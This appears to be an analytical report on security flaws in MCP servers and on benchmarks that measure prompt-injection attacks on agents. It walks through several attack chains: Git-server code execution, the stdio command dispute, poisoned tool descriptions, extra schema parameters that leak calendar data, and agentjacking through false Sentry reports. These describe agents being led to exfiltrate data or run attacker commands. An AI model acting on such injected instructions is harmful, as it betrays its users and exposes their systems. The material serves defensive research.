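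He et al. rate 14 of 24 flaws Critical and seven High, so 87.5% are rated High or Critical. Three of the Critical ratings are for flaws in Anthropic's Git server that the official advisories rate Medium. Using the official ratings for those three would lower the share to 75%.

The specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, although it doesn't define validation. It is therefore only partly right to attribute the flaws, as the paper does, to missing security requirements rather than to isolated mistakes by developers.

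### Why the datasets differ

He and colleagues counted only 11 server flaws, while Shi and colleagues found 35 in the national database alone. Scope doesn't explain the gap, because He and colleagues covered more kinds of software. Even if all 12 records they dropped for passing mentions or poor information were server flaws, their total would be only 23. They must have rejected the other 12 or more as unrelated to AI, missed them in their search, or labelled them as clients or SDKs.

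Two reviewers approved all 30 of the exclusions they sampled. But they presumably applied the same rules, so their agreement doesn't show whether the rules were too strict.

The Markdownify flaw, CVE-2025-5276, is in the dataset of Shi and colleagues but not in that of He and colleagues. The latter also omits two flaws that He and colleagues mention in their paper, CVE-2025-49596 in the official testing tool MCP Inspector and CVE-2025-6514 in the program mcp-remote. They describe the Inspector flaw as critical and cite a report that describes the mcp-remote flaw the same way. These omissions are hard to reconcile with their claim that the filter retained every known high-severity case from public advisories.

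### What disclosures can't show about prevalence

Neither dataset can show what share of servers is vulnerable, because a flaw is recorded only if someone looks for it and reports it. Trend Micro's researchers confirmed 93 flaws by hand in a sample of results from one automated search, more than the two datasets contain together. Records also lag behind discoveries, and most of Padilla's advisories were still under embargo when Padilla wrote.

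The mix of reported flaws also depends on what researchers look for. A program can search source code for an argument that reaches a shell command, and a tester can often demonstrate the flaw with a single call. A server that shows one user's notes to another is harder to detect. The 81.13% figure, which covers reported flaws, may therefore overstate the taint-style share of all flaws.

The data is also unreliable for trends over time. Fourteen of He and colleagues' records appear under January 2025 because their software converts year-only dates to 1 January.

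The dataset from Shi and colleagues is more useful for studying what happens after disclosure. Maintainers had made changes to address 41 of the 53 flaws, but four of those remained exploitable. Repairs took an average of 37.3 days from the first public report. Unpatched flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended, so their total exposure will be longer.

The average repair changed 203.6 lines of code in 3.3 files. Shi and colleagues use this to argue for their own defence, which rewrites tool descriptions instead of code. A typical repair may be smaller, though, because a few large commits can inflate an average and developers often include unrelated changes in the same commit.

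### Markdownify and the internal address

Markdownify is an MCP server that converts documents and web pages into Markdown. Its tool `webpage-to-markdown` takes one argument, `url`. The schema describes `url` as the address of a web page but types it only as a string. Before the patch, the server's code checked only that the address wasn't empty.

The server would therefore fetch internal addresses as well as public ones. This flaw is called *server-side request forgery*, because the request comes from the server's position in the network rather than the attacker's. If Ana runs Markdownify on her laptop and asks for a page on her own network, she gains no new permissions. But if a stranger's text makes the model ask for that page, the stranger has used her network access, although they may need another tool to get the contents out. If a company runs the server for outside users, any of them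 could read pages meant only for the company's own machines.

The table shows three constraints the developer could have put on `url`.

| Constraint | Rejects | Still accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `"format": "uri"` | Text that isn't an address, if the validator enforces formats | Any correctly written internal address |
| `"pattern": "^https?://"` | Addresses that point to local files | Internal web pages |
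| `"pattern": "^https://docs[.]example[.]com/"` | Addresses on any other site | Pages on the approved site that redirect elsewhere |

Only the pattern for an approved site would have blocked a direct request for an internal address. That pattern suits a company that converts only its own documentation, but it would make the tool useless to someone who wants to convert pages from anywhere on the web.

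A contributor instead changed the code to accept only `http` and `https` addresses and reject private network addresses. A user commented that the check was minimal and inherited every possible bypass from the project it was based on. Shi and colleagues agree that the patch was insufficient, and call such changes "mitigations" rather than fixes because a flaw may survive them.

Any check that looks only at the text of a URL can miss requests to internal machines. An ordinary domain name can point to an internal machine, and its owner can change where it points between the check and the request. A public page can also redirect the server to an internal one. The same URL can therefore be safe when it is checked and unsafe when it is used, which no schema can detect. The server has to check the IP address it is about to connect to, and check again after every redirect.

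### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic's official server, mcp-server-git, lets an agent run commands in Git, a program that developers use to track changes to code. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws in the server. Cyata sells security controls for AI agents, but the official advisories confirm that the flaws exist.

| Flaw | What the server allowed | How the maintainers fixed it |
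| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-68143 | `git_init` could create a repository in any folder the server could access | They removed the tool |
| CVE-2025-68144 | `git_diff` and `git_checkout` passed on arguments that Git would read as options, one of which overwrites a file | The server rejects arguments that start with a hyphen and checks that the rest refer to something in the repository |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Calls could name any repository, even if the user had restricted the server to one | The server works out where both paths really lead and checks that the requested one is inside the permitted one |

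A schema could have prevented part of this. If the user restricts the server to one repository, an `enum` containing only that path would reject all other paths, provided the server enforced it. A pattern that forbids an initial hyphen would block the argument that overwrites files. But the maintainers' fixes also follow links in the file system and check what a repository contains, which a schema can't do.

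An attacker could use the Git server alone to turn a folder of login keys into a repository, then read the files into the model's context with other Git tools. To run code, Cyata combined the Git server with Anthropic's filesystem server, which can write files but not run them. Git has a setting that makes it run a command whenever someone stages a file (marks it for the next saved version). Cyata used `git_init` to create a repository in a folder the filesystem server could write to, used that server to add the setting, and staged a file with `git_add`, which made Git run the command.

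Neither server offered a tool for running commands, so a review of each server's tools in isolation could easily have missed the risk. This chain does not use the argument that overwrites files. He and colleagues describe that flaw as a way to run shell commands, but Cyata and the official record describe it as a way to overwrite files.

Removing `git_init` may not remove the danger. If the filesystem server can write inside the one repository the Git server is allowed to use, an attacker could apparently add the same setting there. Cyata advises users to review which servers they run together.

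An attacker could supply every argument in these attacks through prompt injection. Cyata does not report how often a model would follow injected instructions, so its account is evidence only about the servers. On 18 December 2025, the day after the advisories appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation of CVE-2025-68143 and CVE-2025-68144 as "none".

#### Severity and dates in the advisories

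The flaws have very different scores on different versions of the CVSS severity scale.

| Flaw | CVSS 4.0 | Other published score | First fixed version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-68143 | 6.5 (Medium) | 8.8 (High) | 2025.9.25 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | 6.3 (Medium) | 7.1 | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | 6.4 (Medium) | 9.1 (Critical) | 2025.12.18 |

MITRE's official CVE record *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025) gives the score of 6.5, and its 2025 record for CVE-2025-68144 gives the 6.3. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-68144* gives the 7.1 but doesn't include the scale's version. Intruder's *CVE-2025-68143* gives the 8.8, and its *CVE-2025-68145* gives both scores for the flaw in the repository restriction. Both Intruder pages use CVSS 3.1 for the higher score.

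According to Cyata, GitHub's scores were lower because GitHub had adopted the more detailed CVSS 4.0, which separates harm to the vulnerable program from harm to other systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For `git_init`, GitHub recorded no harm to the server itself but high harm to other systems, a distinction missing from the CVSS 3.1 score. None of these scores supports rating all three flaws Critical, as He and colleagues do.

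Sources also disagree about which versions are vulnerable. MITRE's record for CVE-2025-68144 lists 2025.12.17 as the fixed version but describes it as not yet released. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), updated on 20 December, and *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) both list 2025.12.18. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* limits the problem to versions from before 8 December, which conflicts with the advisories and could lead users to keep a vulnerable version.

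Cyata first reported the missing path checks on 24 June 2025 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The next day the report was marked "informative", meaning it didn't count as a vulnerability. Cyata sent a second report on 6 July describing the file-overwriting flaw and the route to code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September and published the CVEs on 17 December, 176 days after the first report. Shi and colleagues measure repair times from the first public report, so their 37.3-day average would not include months of private discussion like these.

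The path checks were still incomplete after December. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package*, `git_add` accepted files from outside the repository until version 2026.1.14. Each tool that takes a path needs its own check, or a shared one that no tool can skip.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes the project's reference servers as educational examples that aren't ready for production. That is fair warning to anyone who installs them, but developers also learn from these examples and may copy their mistakes.

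### The dispute over launch commands

A host starts a local server by running a command from its configuration, then exchanges messages with the server through standard input and output (stdio). In the official Python SDK, the command is a plain string and its arguments are a list of strings, according to the security company Cantina, so one of the most powerful inputs in an MCP setup is only loosely typed.

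On 15 April 2026 the security company OX Security reported what it called a critical, systemic vulnerability in the official MCP SDKs. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* attributes it to a design decision that lets the SDKs run any command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after running the command. OX reports running commands on six live commercial platforms, and its list of affected products has ten entries.

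The table shows four of the cases that OX Security describes.

| Product | Who could supply a command | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letta, a platform for building agents | A logged-in user | The web page offered only remote connections, but the server also accepted stdio |
| LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications | Anyone who could reach the server | The server gave session tokens to visitors who hadn't logged in |
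| Flowise, another such tool | Someone who could submit a server configuration | It restricted the commands, but an option of one permitted command could run others |
| Windsurf, a code editor | The author of a malicious web page | The agent changed the editor's configuration without showing the user the change |

Anthropic called the behaviour "expected". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic telling OX that this isn't a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to OX, Anthropic also considers the developer responsible for sanitising the command.

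The argument that the user gave permission holds when a user reads a command and agrees to run it on their own laptop. It fails for LangFlow, where a stranger supplies the command without the server owner's approval. It also fails for the Windsurf attack as OX describes it. OX calls this attack "zero-click", although it starts when the victim copies a prompt from the attacker's website.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) project proposal on local servers warns that clients with one-click installation can run commands without the user's review or consent. He et al. include a real example, CVE-2026-23523, in which a malicious link could install an attacker's server configuration without adequate confirmation in versions of the desktop host Dive before 0.13.0.

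Anthropic's argument about responsibility is stronger. An SDK receives the command as a string and can't determine whether the developer wrote it or copied it from a stranger's request, just as a type check can't determine where an email address came from. OX's own example of correct use has a fixed command, while its example of bad practice inserts a user's input. Each product in the table also lacked a check that its developers could have added. For instance, Letta's server could have limited connection types to the two that its web page offered.

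OX's figures of more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are misleading about the scale of the problem. A download isn't a vulnerable application, and an application that always runs the same command is safe from this attack. Smimite, a developer who audited an MCP server in response to the report, also considers the technical finding narrower than the headline suggests. OX sells software that detects the unsafe pattern, so it has a commercial interest in the larger number.

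The number of affected products still supports OX's claim that the design is easy to misuse. When OX published its list, three of the ten entries had patches, one had the status "warning", and six were marked only as reported. One company's research can also change the public record considerably. OX's list contains nine distinct CVE identifiers, because two products share one, compared with 24 in He and colleagues' entire dataset.

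OX proposes that the SDK accept only commands from a developer-approved list. Its Flowise case shows that listing program names isn't enough. Flowise permitted `npx`, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages, and OX used one of `npx`'s options to run a different command. A safer list would fix each command with all its arguments and let users choose only from those entries. That would suit a hosted platform with a few supported servers, but not a desktop host whose users install their own servers.

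OX also suggests requiring developers to turn on a setting with "unsafe" in its name before the SDK runs arbitrary commands. This wouldn't stop an attack on an application that turned it on, but it would alert developers who don't realise that a configuration field can run any program. The SDK has been changed before to protect the applications built on it. According to He and colleagues, version 1.24.0 of the TypeScript SDK enabled protection against DNS rebinding, and applications gained it when they updated. That change presumably caused legitimate users little trouble, whereas a ban on arbitrary commands would break many local servers.

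After OX's report, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio connections, according to ITPro, but left responsibility with developers. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project's policy still described the behaviour as part of the trust model. It said that a malicious local server can already run any code because the client has started it, and that stdio "is not a sandbox". That explanation covers a client and server that attack each other, but in the Letta and LangFlow cases the attacker was an outside user who controlled what the client started. The maintainers seem to have documented the risk without changing how the SDK launches commands, so a developer who accepts configuration from users must still decide which commands to allow.

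## Controlled experiments on agents

An attacker who uses prompt injection to exploit a server's flaw needs a model to put the attacker's value into a tool call. Researchers measure how often models do this by connecting agents to tools deliberately made hostile or defective and counting the attacks that succeed.

### Twelve attacks on ten models

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from 2025 or earlier, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5. They took 304 working tools from public MCP servers and wrote 65 user tasks, such as finding national parks in California with hiking trails. They altered copies of the tools to make 405 hostile ones, then combined the tasks and tools into about 2,000 test cases.

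Each agent also had two ordinary servers that could edit files and stop programs. In most attacks, the hostile tool supplied only the instructions, and the agent carried them out with the ordinary servers' permissions, for example by writing an attacker's login key into a file. The researchers inspected the files, the running programs or the tool-call log, and counted an attack as successful if the harm had occurred.

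| Attack | What the attacker controls | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unneeded parameter | An extra argument in the input schema | 76.5% |
| User impersonation | A tool result that pretends to be a new request from the user | 45.7% |
| False error | An error message that demands further actions | 39.2% |
| Prompt injection | Instructions in the tool's description | 20.2% |
| Retrieval injection | Instructions in a file that a harmless tool reads | 20.0% |
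| Prompt injection and user impersonation | Description and result | 56.1% |
| Tool transfer and unneeded parameter | A result that sends the model to a second hostile tool | 53.8% |
| Prompt injection and false error | Description and result | 52.9% |
| Advertising and unneeded parameter | Description and schema | 42.5% |
| Advertising and user impersonation | Description and result | 32.4% |
| Advertising and false error | Description and result | 30.4% |
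| Name collision and false error | Tool name and result | 14.6% |

The average over all twelve attacks is 40.4%, with each attack weighted equally even though some have far fewer cases than others. For instance, the rates for retrieval injection are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only 20 cases per model. Developers have since replaced all the models tested.

### How an unneeded parameter extracts private data

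The most successful attack in MSB is also the one most closely related to typing, because the attacker works entirely through the input schema. Suppose Ana installs a third-party weather server with a tool called `get_forecast`, and has already asked her agent about today's meetings.

1. The server sends a schema with two required strings, `city` and `todays_appointments`. The description says that the appointments help to select the relevant hours.
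2. Ana asks whether she will need an umbrella, and the model chooses `get_forecast`.
3. The model needs a value for each required parameter. It takes the city from Ana's question and the appointments from the calendar entries already in its context.
4. A validator accepts the call. It would have rejected a call without the appointments.
5. The server now knows whom Ana is meeting and when. It returns an accurate forecast, so she has no reason to suspect anything.

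The model never reads an instruction that conflicts with Ana's request, which is why Zhang and colleagues consider the attack hard to detect. Ana could still notice it if her host shows her the arguments before the call and she reads them.

MSB tested a version that requested much less sensitive information. It added a parameter called `llm_model_name` to ordinary tools and checked the logs to see whether the agent filled it in. For eight of the ten models, the attack's success rate was identical to the share of user tasks completed. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 95% on both. This suggests that models nearly always supplied their names when they called the tool. The parameter has no default value, so it was probably required for a valid call.

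This also changes how to read the lowest rate, 36.25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model completed exactly the same share of tasks, and it completed few under most of the other attacks too. It probably leaked less because it called the tool less often, not because it treated the parameter as suspicious.

The agents in this test had no harmless tool for the same job. When Zhang and colleagues added one and advertised the hostile tool with the sentence "This is the best tool in the world", the average success rate fell to 42.5%, ranging from 5% for GPT-4o-mini to 86.25% for GPT-5. They didn't test the two tools together without the advertisement, so the effect of the alternative alone is unknown.

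Models may be more careful with a password or a medical record than with a model's name, which is hardly a secret. The wording of the user's request also matters. All three hosts in MCPSecBench disclosed their list of tools when prompted to, but their answers varied without the prompt. According to Yang and colleagues, some answers contained only the current tool's name or no tool names at all.

### The same attacks on three hosts

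Yang and colleagues ran each of their 17 attacks 15 times on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, an OpenAI agent with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor with its default settings. One attack, involving Cursor's slash commands, applied only to Cursor. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded, then the share in which the host or model refused.

| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
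| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outdated configuration ("schema inconsistencies") | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Prompt telling the model to ignore tool descriptions | 0% / 100% | 26.7% / 73.3% | 100% / 0% |
| Command injection through a flawed server | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Instructions in a file | 33.3% / 13.3% | 0% / 0% | 26.7% / 0% |
| Path traversal through a flawed server | 33.3% / 6.7% | 0% / 0% | 26.7% / 0% |

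The schema-inconsistency test concerns connection settings rather than tool definitions. It causes a denial of service on every host but gives no one additional permissions.

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that the agent resisted the attack. Two attacks had a 0% success rate against the OpenAI agent, but it never refused them. Yang and colleagues explain that many attempts failed because of ordinary errors, such as a path that led to no file. An attacker with the right path might have succeeded. Another attack, in which one tool's description alters another tool's result, succeeded in only 6.7% of runs on Cursor. The researchers attribute this to a limit on repeated tool calls rather than to detection.

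Claude Desktop refused the command injection every time and the other two hosts never did, so the hosts do differ. The experiment can't show whether the model or the surrounding software caused the difference, because both changed from host to host. Fifteen runs also can't rule out a substantial failure rate, since a host that fails 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all fifteen.

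### Privileges in MCP-SafetyBench

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used longer tasks on real MCP servers. The researchers created 245 cases by adding one attack to each task taken from an existing benchmark. The tasks covered five areas, including financial analysis and managing code repositories. One program checked whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checked whether the attacker's goal was met. They tested thirteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, and the attacks succeeded in 29.8% to 48.2% of cases.

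Three of the twenty attack types concern privileges directly:

- *Excessive privileges misuse* leads an agent to use a powerful tool for a task that needs only a weak one. The five earlier MCP benchmarks that the researchers compared with theirs don't cover it.
- *Remote access control* uses tools to gain lasting access to a machine. It succeeded in 13.08% of cases.
- *Identity spoofing* forges the information about who is making a request. It succeeded every time on all thirteen models.

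The perfect score for identity spoofing is weak evidence about the models. The researchers ran this attack by modifying the host, the software between the user and the model, so a real attacker would already need control of the host. The model has no independent way to check an identity that the host supplies.

Poisoned tool descriptions are a more realistic threat from a third-party server, and their success rate varied greatly with the instructions they contained. Descriptions that redirected the model to a different tool worked in 70.63% of cases, while other kinds worked in 19.05% on average. A model may treat advice about which tool to use as a normal part of a description, whereas an embedded shell command looks out of place. Redirection can escalate privileges because the second tool may have permissions the first lacks.

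### Results for 2026 models

No published study appears to have rerun MSB or MCP-SafetyBench on models released in 2026. Recent studies also often test older models. For example, *When the Manual Lies*, a poisoned-tool benchmark published in May 2026, covers eight models, the newest from 2025.

The closest substitute is a separate benchmark, *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which ran 25 attacks on nine models, with five scenarios per attack and three runs of each. *COPEX* changed only the model and kept the agent software and tools the same, which removes the main difficulty in comparing the hosts in MCPSecBench. The table gives success rates for the five newest models.

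| Attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Grok 4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schema doesn't match the tool's code | 80.0% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Description changes the user's parameters | 0% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Request exposes the list of tools | 73.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Instructions in a file | 0% | 0% | 100% | 93.3% | 100% |
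| Average of all 25 attacks | 44.3% | 45.1% | 67.5% | 74.1% | 81.6% |

COPEX tests the kind of schema inconsistency that matters for typing, where the published schema differs from what the server's code does. The high rates in the first row suggest that 2026 models often fail to notice or resist the mismatch. COPEX does not test unneeded parameters.

However, the scenarios may involve more than a mismatch. In a separate trial on four of these models, a filter that read only the user's request, not the schema, reduced this attack's success from at least 80% to zero. The requests themselves must therefore have looked hostile, and the result could be different for an innocent user who connects to a mismatched server. The rates are also unstable. GPT-5.5 scored 53.3% in the main test, but 80% and 100% in two smaller trials with five runs each.

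In another COPEX attack, called excess permission, a server returns more data than the task requires. The attack succeeded in 92.6% of runs across the nine models. The model can't stop a server from sending extra data, so this figure may reflect the server's behaviour as much as the model's.

### Tools with colliding names

MCP lets two servers offer tools with similar or identical names, and the model has to choose between them. Zong and colleagues included attacks that exploit this in 9.39% of their cases. Success rates for such attacks vary widely across MSB, MCPSecBench and COPEX, partly because each defines success differently.

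| Benchmark | What counts as success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSB | The agent uses the copy and then obeys its false error | 14.6% on average |
| MCPSecBench | The host selects the hostile tool | 100% on all three hosts |
| COPEX | The agent calls the look-alike tool | 58.5% on average |

In MSB, Zhang and colleagues added `_v1` to the name of a genuine tool and tested the collision only in combination with a false error, so the attack succeeded only if the model both called the copy and obeyed the error. GPT-5 scored 0%, but it obeyed false errors in only 1.3% of cases even when it had no other tool to choose, so it could have called the copy many times without the attack succeeding. The low figure from MSB therefore doesn't show that models can recognise a copy.

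In COPEX, eight of the nine models scored exactly 60%. The simplest explanation is that three of the five scenarios always worked on them and two never did. If so, the result depended on how the researchers wrote the scenarios and hardly at all on the model. The scoring method also mattered in a smaller trial with four models, where Birhan and colleagues got 60% when a program checked for the tool call, but 100% when a language model judged whether the agent had trusted the tool.

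Yang and colleagues asked Cursor why it had picked one of two tools with the same description, and it answered that the choice was arbitrary. Models can't reliably explain their own choices, but this answer is plausible because nothing in the definitions distinguished the tools. A stricter input schema wouldn't help, since an attacker can copy the schema along with the name.

### Do more capable models resist more?

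In MSB, models that completed more tasks also tended to fall for more attacks. Across the ten models, the correlation between average task completion and average attack success is about 0.81. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rates of both, at 86.4% and 60.9%. But some of this correlation comes from the test's design. When a tool has an unneeded parameter, a model can complete the task only by making the call that leaks the model's name, so any model that uses tools well will score badly on that attack.

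GPT-5 doesn't fit the pattern well. It completed 84.3% of tasks, yet attacks succeeded only 37.2% of the time, below the average for all models. Its resistance was limited to particular kinds of deception. It almost never acted on false errors or obeyed a tool that impersonated the user, but instructions in a tool's description succeeded in 48.9% of cases, more than twice the average, and instructions in a file succeeded in 30%. The three attacks that used an unneeded parameter accounted for 58% of the successful attacks against it.

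Zong and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in their thirteen models, with a correlation of −0.572 between completing tasks and resisting attacks. They argue that training a model to follow instructions precisely also makes it follow malicious ones. Comparing models can't confirm this, because the models also differ in size, safety training and developer.

Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by running the same model, Qwen3 8B, with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before it answers. Thinking raised task completion from 51.2% to 65.0% and attack success from 47.2% to 57.1%, so extra competence made this small model easier to exploit. Zong and colleagues found no significant difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models, but they compared different models rather than two modes of the same model.

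Results for 2026 models are mixed. In COPEX, both Claude models did much better than two small models with about three billion parameters each, which averaged 61.1% and 64.5%, while Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3 did worse than the small models. GPT-5.5 was safer than the older GPT-4.1 against direct prompt injection, which succeeded 20% of the time compared with 60% for GPT-4.1. But it was more vulnerable to instructions in a file, which succeeded every time against GPT-5.5 and never against GPT-4.1.

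The size of these gaps depends partly on which model scores the attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored most of those in COPEX. When Birhan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 score the same runs, GPT-5.5's measured rate fell from 64.9% to 49.8%, and Opus 4.7's rose from 31.5% to 35.2%. Opus's rate was still lower, but by 15 percentage points instead of 33.

### Frequency, persistent attackers and schema strictness

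None of these rates measures how often attacks happen, because the researchers put an attack into every test case. Birhan and colleagues note that real risk also depends on how common attacks are and what access and resources they need. The 76.5% success rate for unneeded parameters would be possible even if almost no public servers used them.

The rates can also understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. MSB inserts the same few sentences into many tools, and COPEX has five prepared scenarios per attack. A real attacker could rewrite a message until it worked, or send it again. An attack that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

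No experiment here isolates the effect of a stricter schema. The nearest comparison is in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes MCPBench, a benchmark with 847 scenarios and three models from 2024. Attacks succeeded in 53.7% of cases with MCP and 26.4% with other ways of connecting tools. The comparison changes the whole connection method, and the paper attributes the largest gap, in attacks that spread from one server to another, to missing isolation between servers. The results therefore can't show how much a pattern or an `enum` would help.

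Researchers could test one model on the same poisoned notes with each of the four versions of `read_note`, changing nothing else. An enforced pattern blocks Ana's login key whatever the model does, so researchers would learn more about the notes that the pattern still permits, and about whether a model that can't get the key tries another tool. A second test could make an unneeded parameter required in half the runs and optional in the rest, to measure how much private data models hand over only because the schema requires it.

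## Escalation through third-party servers

A benchmark attack succeeds when the agent takes a harmful action, but in deployed software, how much an attacker gains from that action depends on whose permissions the agent or server uses. In published cases, attackers misuse five kinds of authority: another server's tools, an earlier user's login, the server's own credentials, the trust between programs on one machine, and the host's power to add servers. Most recorded vulnerabilities involve a flawed tool that mishandles a harmful argument, but several of these attacks work even if every tool does what its developer intended.

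### Another server's tools

*Jumping the line*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in April 2025, demonstrates how a server can attack through other servers' tools. Suppose Ana already has a shell tool, which runs commands on her laptop, and installs a third-party server with a tool that supposedly describes her computer. The host adds the tool's description to the model's context, and the description falsely says that the user's operating system needs a prefix before every command. The prefix is itself a command, meant to let every account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home folder. If Ana then asks how much disk space she has left, the model adds the prefix to the command it sends to her shell tool.

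The attacker starts with control of one server that Ana has connected, and can then influence commands that run under her account. The assistant never calls the hostile tool, so asking Ana to approve calls to it would not stop the attack. She could still refuse the altered command if the shell tool requires approval. But Trail of Bits points out that some code editors let users approve commands automatically, and that people often consult an assistant about things they don't know well enough to check.

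The host lacks a check to limit which tools a description can affect. Trail of Bits reports that the clients and models it tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction, but it gives no success rate. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, instructions in tool descriptions succeeded only 20.2% of the time on average, so other wordings and models could give quite different results.

A stricter schema for the hostile tool would not help, because the instruction is in its description. Restricting the shell tool could help. If it accepted only a few fixed commands instead of any string, the model could not add the prefix.

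Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration of May 2025, described by Beretta and colleagues, shows that an attacker doesn't need to run a server. The attacker could write only in a public repository, but the owner's agent could also read private ones, and it published material from them. No control stopped the agent from moving private material to a public place or limited its access to what its owner's task required. A private repository's name is a valid argument, so a type check would accept it. An `enum` containing only the public repository would have kept the agent out of the others, but the owner would have to change it for each task.

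A similar attack can reach the developer's own machine. Sentry collects error reports from running applications. Each application submits reports with a key called a DSN, which developers routinely include in the public code of their web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes how Tenet Security used these keys to submit false error reports that looked like Sentry's repair advice. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix open errors, Sentry's MCP server returns the planted text, and the agent runs the recommended command with the developer's privileges.

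Tenet claims an 85% success rate across popular coding agents and says it confirmed the attack on more than 100 real targets. It also found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept a false report, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them use a coding agent that would read the report.

### An earlier user's login

Suppose Ana's employer runs a shared notes server that fetches files from a cloud drive. Ana logs in to the drive, and the server keeps her access token in memory. When Ben's agent later calls `read_note`, the server uses Ana's token. Ben receives a file that only Ana may read, without having stolen her token. The drive can't detect the mistake because the token is genuine and comes from the server it was issued to.

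Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this problem *caller identity confusion*. They looked for it in 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, which they took from two existing collections. Their program, MCPAuthChecker, works in three stages:

1. It finds the point in the code where a tool call starts to run.
2. It follows the code from there to any sensitive operation, such as opening a file, and looks for a check on the current caller.
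3. If there is an authorization check but its effect is unclear, it runs the server locally and sends a call to see whether the operation succeeds without a new authorization.

When the researchers tested the program against code they had checked themselves, it recognised 92.3% of authorization logic in Python and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript. Its false positive rates were 4.2% and 4.8%, respectively.

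Huang and colleagues report that 2,846 servers (46.4%) were insecure. That figure combines three patterns, only one of which clearly matches what happened to Ana.

| Pattern | Servers | Share of servers with a result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No authorization check | 1,279 | 23.7% |
| One check, which the server stores and reuses | 242 | 4.5% |
| Checks during use that are partial or rely on stored state | 1,639 | 30.4% |
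| At least one of these patterns | 2,846 | 52.7% |

The first three rows add up to 3,160, more than the 2,846 insecure servers, apparently because some servers show more than one pattern. The last column uses a different total from the study's headline. The detailed results list 2,554 servers as secure and 2,846 as insecure, for a total of 5,400. The 46.4% figure is calculated from all 6,137 servers, which counts the other 737 as if they were secure.

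If every MCP server in the second and third rows keeps an authorization and reuses it regardless of the caller, the total is at most 1,881, or 34.8% of those with a result. The counts therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most servers do this. A server with no authorization check has a different problem, because it has no earlier decision to reuse. Some of these servers may not need a check, for instance if they only return a public weather forecast.

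An attacker also needs a way to call the server after someone else has authorized it. A stranger can't directly call a local server that communicates only with the host that started it. The study doesn't report how many of the insecure servers accept calls over a network, so its rates measure how common insecure code is, not how many systems are exposed.

In one example, a Slack server logs in at startup with a powerful token and uses it for every call. Anyone who can reach the server can read and post messages as the token's account. Huang and colleagues present this as a real attack, but they worked from source code and local tests, not live systems.

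They also reviewed 87 popular projects related to MCP, each with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub. Eight (9.2%) had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server. Two of the eight flaws already had CVE identifiers, and the developers of a third project had fixed theirs. The large study found some insecure pattern in about 65% of the servers with over 1,000 stars. The smaller review's rate is lower, as expected, because it counted only flaws that could let an attacker run commands.

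A related flaw affected Obot, a platform whose gateway connects users to MCP servers. According to GitLab's *GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp* (2026), the gateway checked that users had logged in but not whether they had permission to use the server they named. Any user who had a server's ID could call its tools.

Stricter types can't stop this kind of escalation, because Ben's call contains the same arguments as Ana's would. The server has to connect each stored authorization to a verified caller. Huang and colleagues' sample code for this is a poor model for new servers. It creates a session in the opening handshake, which the July 2026 revision of MCP removed, and identifies the caller by a name that the caller apparently supplies.

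### The server's own credentials

Kong Konnect is a platform for managing API gateways, which receive requests for a company's web services and pass them on. Kong's MCP server let an agent look up the gateways' configuration and analyse their traffic. OSV's copy of the official vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-13341* (2026), describes a flaw in versions of the server before 1.0.0. A remote attacker could inject a prompt through analytics data and cause API requests the user hadn't intended.

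The record gives only a short description, but the likely sequence is as follows:

1. An attacker sends a request containing instructions to one of the company's web services, and the gateway records it.
2. An employee asks an agent about recent traffic.
3. The MCP server returns the recorded text, and the model follows the instructions.
4. The model calls the server's other tools, and the server carries out the calls with its own access token.

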